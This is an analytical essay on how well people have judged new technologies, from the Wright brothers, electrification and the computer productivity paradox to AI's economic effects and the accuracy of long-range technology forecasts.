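$L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the wing area in square feet and $V$ the speed in miles per hour. The number $k$, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat surface facing it. $C$ depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took it from a table Lilienthal had published.

Engineers had used 0.005 for $k$ since the eighteenth century. The Wrights' measurements pointed to about 0.0033, close to a figure Langley had published in 1891. Their 1901 glider had about 300 square feet of wing. At 20 miles an hour, with $C$ at 0.5, the old coefficient gives a lift of 300 pounds and the new one 198. The glider and its pilot together weighed about 240 pounds, so there was enough lift to keep them up according to the old coefficient, but not according to the new one.

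The wrong coefficient explained only part of the problem. Wilbur had found that the glider produced little more than a third of the lift he had calculated, but correcting $k$ lowers the prediction only to two thirds of his original figure. Much of the remaining gap came from the difference in wing shape. Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the wing he had tested, but the Wrights' wings were shorter and broader, with a different curve.

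They discovered this in the autumn of 1901 with a wooden box about six feet long, a fan, and balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. A balance compared the lift of a small model wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so the result did not depend on $k$. They tried up to 200 shapes and measured nearly 50 systematically. Long, narrow wings gave more lift than short, broad ones of the same area. Each wing of the 1901 glider measured 22 feet by 7, so they built the next glider with wings of 32 feet by 5, about the same area. It flew more than 600 feet in October 1902. By then they had also added a movable rudder, which solved most of the steering problem Wilbur described in his lecture.

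Outsiders had almost no way to see this progress. The brothers sent results to Chanute but did not publish their tables. The longest glides got no longer for more than a year after August 1901, although during that time the Wrights learned how to design a wing that worked. Meanwhile, newspapers reported Langley's expensive failures.

Even the Wright brothers reacted in opposite ways to discovering errors in the accepted figures. Wilbur had despaired, but Orville later found the errors encouraging. According to their biographer Fred Kelly, whom O'Malley quotes, Orville thought they meant that people needed more knowledge, rather than that flight was impossible.

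### Why hardly anyone noticed

Early news of the 1903 flights was scarce and often wrong. A newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, reported a flight of three miles. According to Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, the Associated Press's man in Dayton turned the story down. Captain Ferber, a French officer who was building his own aeroplane, received details from Chanute. A letter quoted in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* shows that Ferber thought the machine had flown 266 metres four times in a row, though only the last flight went about that far. He judged the experiment less grand than he had expected, but still "a new fact".

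In 1904 the Wrights moved their tests to a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton and invited the local newspapers to the first test. About fifty people came, including a dozen or more reporters. The wind was weak and the engine ran badly, so the machine travelled only about 60 feet. One or two reporters came back the next day, saw no better result, and never returned. In June Scientific American reported on a 26 May trial, saying the brothers had kept it very secret and few people had seen it.

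Wilbur flew a full circle that September while a beekeeper named A. I. Root watched. Root described the flights in his magazine, Gleanings in Bee Culture, and sent an account to Scientific American, which did not use it. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Passengers on a nearby tramline saw some of the flights and asked a Dayton newspaper why it had not reported them. "We just didn't believe it," its city editor told Kelly years later. As a young reporter eleven miles from the pasture, Kelly had also seen an item about the Wrights and dismissed it without checking.

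In *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (January 1906), Scientific American's editor doubted the Wrights' claims, partly because he thought American reporters would surely have uncovered such a story. But the reporters had ignored it because they thought it impossible, so their silence gave him almost no new evidence. He then investigated, as the newspapers had not, by sending eleven questions to the 17 witnesses the Wrights had named. In April he published a summary of the replies in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, along with the brothers' statement that they had made 160 flights.

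Checking the Wrights' claims had never been difficult. In December 1905 a member of the Aéro Club de France cabled a young relative in Ohio to ask him to investigate, and the relative's father, Henry Weaver, went to Dayton. It was too late in the year to see a flight, but Weaver interviewed a banker's family and a farmer who had watched the machine circle the field, and he left convinced that the Wrights had flown. Most members of the club still did not believe his report, and several hoped that a Frenchman would fly first.

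Kelly, the Wrights' authorized biographer, blamed the press and insisted that the brothers were not secretive. His account is a little too kind to them. They asked visitors not to take photographs, and they did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908, while they tried to sell the machine without letting anyone copy it. A sceptic in 1907 had only testimony to go on and could reasonably want a demonstration, but rejecting the claim without talking to the witnesses was much less reasonable.

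In late 1905, the US Army's Board of Ordnance told the Wrights that it would take no action until a machine had flown level with an operator aboard, although Wilbur had already flown one for 24 miles.

### Acceptance in 1908

Reporters watched the Wrights fly in North Carolina in May 1908. On 8 August, near Le Mans, France, Wilbur flew before a crowd that included many members of the Aéro Club, according to Dayton History Books. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but French aviators could see how well he controlled the machine, and leading sceptics apologized. In November, Wilbur wrote to Chanute that the French seemed to be making up for their "former abuse" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*).

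Some critics still doubted that aeroplanes would be useful. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, reported that Newcomb did not share the public's belief in great practical progress. In *Tesla on Aeroplanes* (1908), the electrical inventor Tesla played down the latest flights and predicted that a successful machine would be different. Both men were judging the aeroplane's importance, which a demonstration flight could not settle. The Wrights did not foresee the aeroplane's importance either. In a 1923 broadcast that Today in Science History quotes, Orville said that at the time of the first flight they could not have imagined thousands of aeroplanes fighting in the air within fifteen years.

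The Wrights also overestimated their lead. Wilbur had predicted that nobody else would solve the problem independently for at least five years, and he repeated this to Chanute around the beginning of 1908. On 13 January 1908 Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel. French builders had studied descriptions of the Wrights' gliders, so Wilbur could have argued that their work was not independent, but customers who wanted an aeroplane no longer had to wait for the Wrights.

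### When airliners stopped getting faster

After 1908 it was easy to underestimate aircraft, and for the next fifty years people who expected them to get much faster were right. The table gives approximate cruising speeds.

| Airliner | Entered service | Cruising speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Trimotor | 1926 | 105 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 200 |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1947 | 310 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 570 |
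| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 560 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 1,350 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 560 |

Between the DC-3 and the 707, airliner speed doubled about every fifteen years. At that rate, airliners would have flown at about 4,900 miles an hour by 2003. Even a cautious observer in the 1960s had good reason to think the 707 would soon look slow. Military aircraft had passed the speed of sound in 1947 and twice that speed in 1953. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to developing a supersonic airliner, and Boeing later designed one to fly at about 1,800 miles an hour.

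Congress stopped paying for Boeing's design in 1971. Britain and France built Concorde, but only their national airlines bought it, and they put just fourteen into service. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 660 miles an hour at cruising height, so Concorde used far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. Its sonic boom also led the United States and other countries to ban supersonic passenger flights over land. Air France retired its Concordes in May 2003, and British Airways followed in October.

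Engineers had shown that airliners could fly much faster, but too few passengers would pay what it cost. No one could have predicted this from the speed record alone, although the rise in air resistance and the noise were both known in the 1950s. A flight from London to New York takes about as long today as it did on a 707 in 1960.

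## Electric motors and computers before productivity rose

Electric motors and computers, unlike supersonic airliners, sold well, but national statistics showed little benefit for decades after businesses began installing them. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review for the New York Times, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox.

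Productivity is output relative to what goes into producing it. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital (mainly buildings and machines) combined, so it rises when a firm produces more with the same workers and equipment. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that US total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, while computers were spreading through ordinary offices.

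Some economists thought the statistics were missing the productivity gains from computers, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought the gains were real but would take a long time to arrive. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), he supported this view with the history of American factories, which took some forty years to get the full benefit of electric power.

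### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines. It turned metal line shafts that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

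At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a Connecticut textile mill of the 1890s where one motor drove 1,200 looms. Other factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a department could stop without affecting the rest. In the final stage, unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Unit drive became the usual system only after the First World War, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

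Saving power was never the main benefit of electric motors. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving comes to less than 1% of total cost.

The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Once machines no longer had to line up with a shaft, managers could place them in the order the work passed through them. Without belts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere, and the rooms were lighter and cleaner. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that firms could build cheaper, single-floor factories because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who had adopted electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20 or 30% with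 the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

Some people knew what electric motors could do almost twenty years before the national productivity figures rose. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed them even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. But these people were enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, and Devine thinks they were well ahead of ordinary practice.

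Most factories changed slowly, for sensible reasons. Few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new buildings. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign machines that they had always built to run from a belt. In many places electricity became cheap only when power companies cut their prices during the 1910s. In 1962, one shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its line shafts.

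### What the factory statistics showed

The table gives Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The two productivity columns are indexes that equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

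David puts electric motors' share of factory power at 11% in 1904 and the halfway point in the 1920s, slightly later than Devine does. Either way, motors went from a novelty to about half of all factory power while output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half. Anyone judging the electric motor by productivity statistics in 1919 would have thought it a minor improvement.

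Part of the delay is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share $s$ of output comes from a new method that needs a fraction $a$ less labour and capital per unit. The average input per unit is then $1 - as$, and productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{a\,\dot{s}}{1 - as},$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the speed at which the share is rising. New methods often spread slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again at the end. The usual formula for this pattern makes $\dot{s}$ proportional to $s(1-s)$. If the new method saves 30% of inputs, productivity then grows about six times as fast when half of output uses the method as when 5% does, and its growth peaks at a share of about 54%. David makes the same general point, that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes the 50% mark.

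Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in productivity. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests that something common to all of them was at work. Electrification was common to them, but so was the rising cost of labour. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this migration, and new laws in the early 1920s kept most later migrants out. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to make each worker more productive. Firms were also reorganizing jobs and buildings at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much electricity would have achieved by itself.

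Ristuccia and Solomou go further and use electricity, the example everyone accepts, to argue against the theory that economists built on such cases. According to that theory, a general purpose technology (one with uses across the whole economy, such as steam power) must eventually raise long-run growth. David himself wrote that nothing guarantees a payoff, and that firms may waste a great deal on approaches they later abandon.

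### Computers and the doubters

David argued that in the late 1980s computers had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1900. Computers provided 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. If David was right, Solow was looking for productivity gains too early.

The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler explanation, which was that computers made up too little of the economy's capital to matter much. Economists estimate what a type of capital contributes to growth by multiplying its share of national income by its own rate of growth. From 1987 to 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year but earned only 0.9% of national income. Software grew by 15% and earned 0.7%. Together they added

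$$0.009 \times 17 + 0.007 \times 15 \approx 0.26$$

percentage points a year to growth. David replied that this might be correct but could not explain why the rest of productivity growth had collapsed. He also pointed out that the calculation assumes computers earn only an ordinary return, with no wider benefits.

Jack Triplett, another economist, rejected the comparison with electricity because computer prices were falling much faster than electricity prices had. David cited Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, against 7.0% for electric power from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the estimate for computers was too low. David replied that larger programs had used up much of computers' extra speed, and that the pace of change depended in any case on how quickly firms could reorganize. The second reply seems better, since the price of electricity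 had not held back factory owners with sound buildings full of shafts.

Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt raised a more awkward objection in 1997. They accepted that computers might raise productivity in the long run but called the long run "uncomfortably vague". Any number of disappointing years can be explained as delay, and David set no date by which he would abandon his argument if productivity had not risen.

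US labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. In 2000 Sichel and Stephen Oliner credited computers with about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s. This was consistent with Sichel's earlier calculation, because computers had since become a larger part of the economy. That calculation was sound for its time, but readers who took it as a lasting judgment on computers were misled.

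Productivity growth had picked up earlier in some industries. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares manufacturing sectors that invested heavily in computers with those that did not. Before 1973, labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year in the sectors that invested heavily and 3.1% in the others. From 1990 to 1996, it grew by 5.7% a year in the first group and 2.6% in the second. The comparison can't prove that computers caused the difference, but it shows that national averages could hide a large change, as they had when cotton was a small part of the British economy.

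Productivity rose, as David had forecast, but the rise supports his theory less than it seems to. Some of the gain came from faster progress in making computers, which did not depend on reorganizing offices. The boom was also short, and labour productivity grew by only about 1.4% a year for the next fifteen years. Investors who expected quick results from the web lost money in companies such as Boo.com, which the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* mentions, during the years when productivity was rising fastest. David himself had warned against using the dynamo to predict the course of computers, and thought close matches between the two sets of figures were probably coincidence.

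### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how statistics can exaggerate the delay. A firm that adopts a new general purpose technology has to train people and redesign its work. David reported that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, partly because of such learning. Spending on training and redesign creates something valuable, but national accounts record most of it as an ordinary cost rather than as investment.

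The table uses invented figures for a firm that employs the same number of people for the same hours throughout. For two years, some of them spend their time learning and reorganizing instead of making goods. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Goods sold | Training and new methods | Total produced | Growth in measured productivity | Growth in true productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
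| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | +5.6% | +5% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 | +21.1% | +9.5% |

A statistician who counts only the goods sees a slump in year 1, though the staff produced as much as before. In year 3 the statistician sees growth of 21%, more than twice the true rate, because the firm has stopped investing and is using what it built. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J. For a fuller calculation, the statistician would also count the firm's new know-how as capital and attribute part of the gain in year 3 to the two million dollars spent on it.

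Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US total factor productivity for uncounted investment linked to computer hardware and software. Their estimate was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, while annual labour productivity growth slowed by well over a percentage point after 2004. The J-curve can therefore account for only a small part of that slowdown, and for none of it if the gap had been widening just as fast before 2004.

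The theory also carries some of the risk that Blinder and Quandt saw. Useful and useless technologies would both produce a dip in their early years, so an economist needs separate evidence that the training and reorganizing created something of value, such as a higher stock-market valuation of the firms that did it.

### Whether AI will follow the same path

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI, comparing it with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing methods, turning them into products, and adopting those products, which all happen at different speeds. They argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly. Benchmark scores measure progress in methods and are poor evidence of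 economic effects. Narayanan wrote in slides for a World Bank conference that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades."

Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* summarizes the "normal technology" view as expecting substantial consequences from AI but no fundamental change in the human condition. The thesis does not depend on the latest model. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in August 2025, interest in the essay surged, and its authors' website, AI as Normal Technology, said that people persuaded by one disappointing release had probably misunderstood the argument. That position is consistent, but it also means that an impressive release would not count against the thesis. Rapid adoption could, for example if a hospital system or a court handed over consequential decisions to AI within a few years.

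The main reply came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms people at nearly everything within a few years. The reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, and that the resulting systems will make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. The disagreement is about who does the reorganizing. Electric motors could not redesign factories, so factories had to wait for engineers, toolmakers and owners. An AI system able to do the engineers' and managers' work might remove much of that wait. It would still need time to put up buildings, and permission from owners and regulators unless it also changed how people make those decisions. History can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier technology could have done such work.

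oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a narrower logical point. Effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike anything before it, so a slow start does not show that AI belongs with electricity. This seems right, and it applies to the other side too, since rapid adoption of chatbots would not show that AI will start improving itself. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. That could make firms slower to trust AI with important work, which would help Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast even if it undermined their comparison.

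### AI and output so far

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. The researchers compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, before and after adoption, and counted commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work in conversation with a programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

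Much less of this reached the public. Demirer and colleagues report that commits rose 180%, while projects rose 50% and releases only 30%, so each release took more than twice as many commits as before. Some of the extra commits may only reflect AI agents saving their work in smaller steps than a person would. App stores received moderately more new apps, but people have limited time for apps, and total use did not increase. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, also reports no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

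Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and approve the release, and these steps hold back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI's work is a poor replacement for the human part. A standard formula shows how restrictive that is. Let $A$ be the work AI speeds up and $H$ the work people must still do, both equal to 1 at the start, and suppose for illustration that they matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives an output of

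$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $A$ rises to 2.8, the increase found for commits, output rises by 24%, and even if $A$ grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. If people or machines also found a way to double $H$, output would at least double. Factories were in a similar position while they used new motors to turn old shafts. The estimate reflects the tools and working habits of one period. It would no longer apply if AI took over the checking and approving, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects.

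A 30% increase in app releases is as large as the gains in output that Crocker's manufacturers reported in 1901. But the manufacturers were counting goods that customers bought, and many of the new apps may have no users.

Other researchers found a much smaller effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on over 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the resulting rise in productivity at 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. In a randomized trial in early 2025,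 by contrast, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

Timing explains part of the gap between 3.6% and 180%, because agents that work by themselves were rare in 2024, but not all of it, since Demirer and colleagues found a 40% effect for the oldest and simplest tools. The methods also differed. One team followed people who had chosen to adopt a tool, perhaps because they had a busy project ahead, while the other inferred AI use from the code. The size of the gain remains uncertain even in the occupation with the best records.

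National statistics are even less sensitive to AI's effects. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged AI's effect on measured productivity "small but growing", but that was before chatbots. If programmers earned 2% of national income, a figure chosen only for illustration, a calculation like Sichel's would show that a 3.6% gain in their productivity raises national output by about 0.07%, and a 30% gain raises it by 0.6%. Spread over three years, even the larger gain would add only 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, which often changes by more than a point from one year to the next.

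## A list of one hundred innovations forecast in 1967, and what made some forecasts good

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, a book of speculation about the following 33 years. It included a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Because they published the whole list with a deadline, later readers could score every forecast on it.

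### Scoring the list

The best-known scoring of the forecasts is in Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* He asked eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities to judge them independently. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Each judge rated each forecast from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong", and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

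The judges gave some of their best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers", "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" and cheap worldwide communication. Among the worst-rated forecasts were human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive defences against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, according to the abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* on the Bell Labs website. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%.

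The total depends partly on the scoring rule. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail, though most judges thought it had come true. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would pass, though only half the judges thought it had come true. The futurist Andy Hines scored the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. His strict count is near Albright's, but a more generous count that included the near misses would be 74%.

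Muehlhauser thought Albright's method reasonable but the result hard to interpret. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was, so we can't tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious. Some were also too vague to judge, such as one that predicted new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills, and the judges disagreed widely about forecasts of this kind. Muehlhauser also noted that averaging such ratings is technically improper, because the difference between a 2 and a 3 may not equal the difference between a 3 and a 4, though he doubted that this changed the overall result.

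It is also unclear how far Kahn and Wiener meant to predict anything. They wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. But they introduced the list by saying that responsible people thought each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, they were far too confident. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general knowledge questions, who are typically right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

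On a milder reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed only that most of the innovations had a good chance, perhaps 65% or more. They would then have expected at least about 60 to arrive, and 45 is still well short of that. Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers chances from about 17% to 83%. He concludes that they must have given everything on the main list a chance above 83%. That may be too exact, since two lists can differ on average and still overlap, but it is hard to find a reading on which they were not overconfident.

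### Other sets of old forecasts

A rate of 45% is not unusually low. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, a more lenient standard than a fixed deadline. People with general technical expertise did at most slightly better, and specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. People chose which predictions to make, so the specialists may have attempted harder ones.

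Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This is evidence against the popular belief, encouraged by lists of famous mistakes, that people who doubt a new technology are usually wrong. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The Wrights' failure to foresee air warfare fits this pattern.

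Military forecasters seem to have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only subjects they knew. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

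These predictions had an easier test to pass. A technology counted as real if any country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to assess. They cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within six years for a forecast twenty years ahead. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as a success even if the technology arrived fifteen years early.

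Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious gap. They did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, so an army that prepared for all 81 could still have been surprised. Both men also worked for the Army's research laboratory, which uses such forecasts to choose projects, so they had some interest in finding the forecasts reliable.

They also mention a small study that comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right only about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

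### Whether the record is good enough

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics replied that nobody can see that far ahead, so he looked at how earlier forecasters had done. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) describes a study he commissioned of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers he chose because they were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. Researchers from a firm called Arb took predictions only from the writers' nonfiction. The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead.

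| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous ones | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He thought Heinlein's record was bad, especially because only one of his 17 difficult predictions that could be scored came true. Karnofsky concluded that thoughtful people often get 40 to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right, which he considered respectable. He treated overconfidence as a separate fault, and thought Kahn and Wiener had made a reasonable list but claimed too much for it.

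The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that futurists' record is quite bad overall and that this counts against present attempts to predict the distant future (Linch 2022, *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*). Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than about 10% for accuracy. He blamed their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. The better forecasters he found had deep knowledge of their own industries, which does not fit Wise's result. However, he picked them from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who were right.

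Much of the disagreement arises because assessors choose different forecasters and mark them more or less strictly. Scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has published long lists of predictions, vary widely. Hines reports that Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. Karnofsky cites outside assessors who found about as many true as false among Kurzweil's ten-year predictions, and almost three false for each true one among his twenty-year predictions. Luu scored another list of Kurzweil's predictions at 7%.

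Neither man could say how an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same questions, so "fine" and "bad" have no firm meaning here. But Karnofsky's practical argument requires only a modest record. If even a third of such forecasts come true, people have good reason to prepare for a major predicted event, though not to make plans that work only if it happens.

### Why computers were easier to predict

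Albright suggested that computer forecasts succeeded because the trends behind them were already visible in 1967. Computing and communications equipment had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and continued to do so. Kott and Perconti's results fit this explanation, since the military forecasts also did best on information technologies.

Another possible reason is that many of the successful innovations already existed in some form. By 1967 large firms owned computers, satellites relayed television across the Atlantic, and physicists had been building lasers for seven years. Kahn and Wiener only had to predict wider use of these, whereas human hibernation had never been achieved at all. But an early version was not enough to guarantee success. American engineers dug a huge crater with a nuclear explosive in 1962, yet the programme behind it ended in the 1970s without producing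 a commercial mine.

One list is not enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test is to take many technologies with measured costs, extend each cost trend forward from a past date, and compare the result with what happened. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using records for products as different as transistors, beer and polyester fibre.

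### How quickly the error of a trend grows

Their model uses the logarithm of cost, so that equal steps stand for equal percentage changes. If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shock $n_t$ is a random amount that differs each year, with standard deviation $K$. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line after a bad year.

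To forecast the cost $\tau$ years ahead, a forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes and assumes that this average will continue. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks build up, adding $K^2\tau$ to the expected squared error. The measured average also differs somewhat from the true drift, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which adds $K^2\tau^2/m$. The forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same record too. If $\hat{K}$ is the estimate, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $r$ times $\hat{K}$, and the result that Farmer and Lafond derive can be written as

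$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,\tau\,(m+\tau)}{m\,(m-3)}}.$$

Solar panels make a convenient example. In 2013 they cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. The record contained 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10, or a fall of about 10% a year, and shocks of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is $82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17}$, or about 15 cents. The formula gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{32 \times 17 \times 50}{33 \times 30}} \approx 5.24.$$

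Multiplying this by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm, so the real price could easily differ from the forecast by a factor of 2.2 in either direction. Doubling that error in the logarithm, which should cover about 95% of cases, gives a range from 3 to 72 cents.

The next table gives the typical error for the same shocks of 0.15, by the length of the record and how far ahead the forecaster looks. A value of 2 means the cost could easily be double or half the forecast.

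| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

A short record does little harm to next year's forecast but makes a forecast for twenty years ahead almost useless for many purposes.

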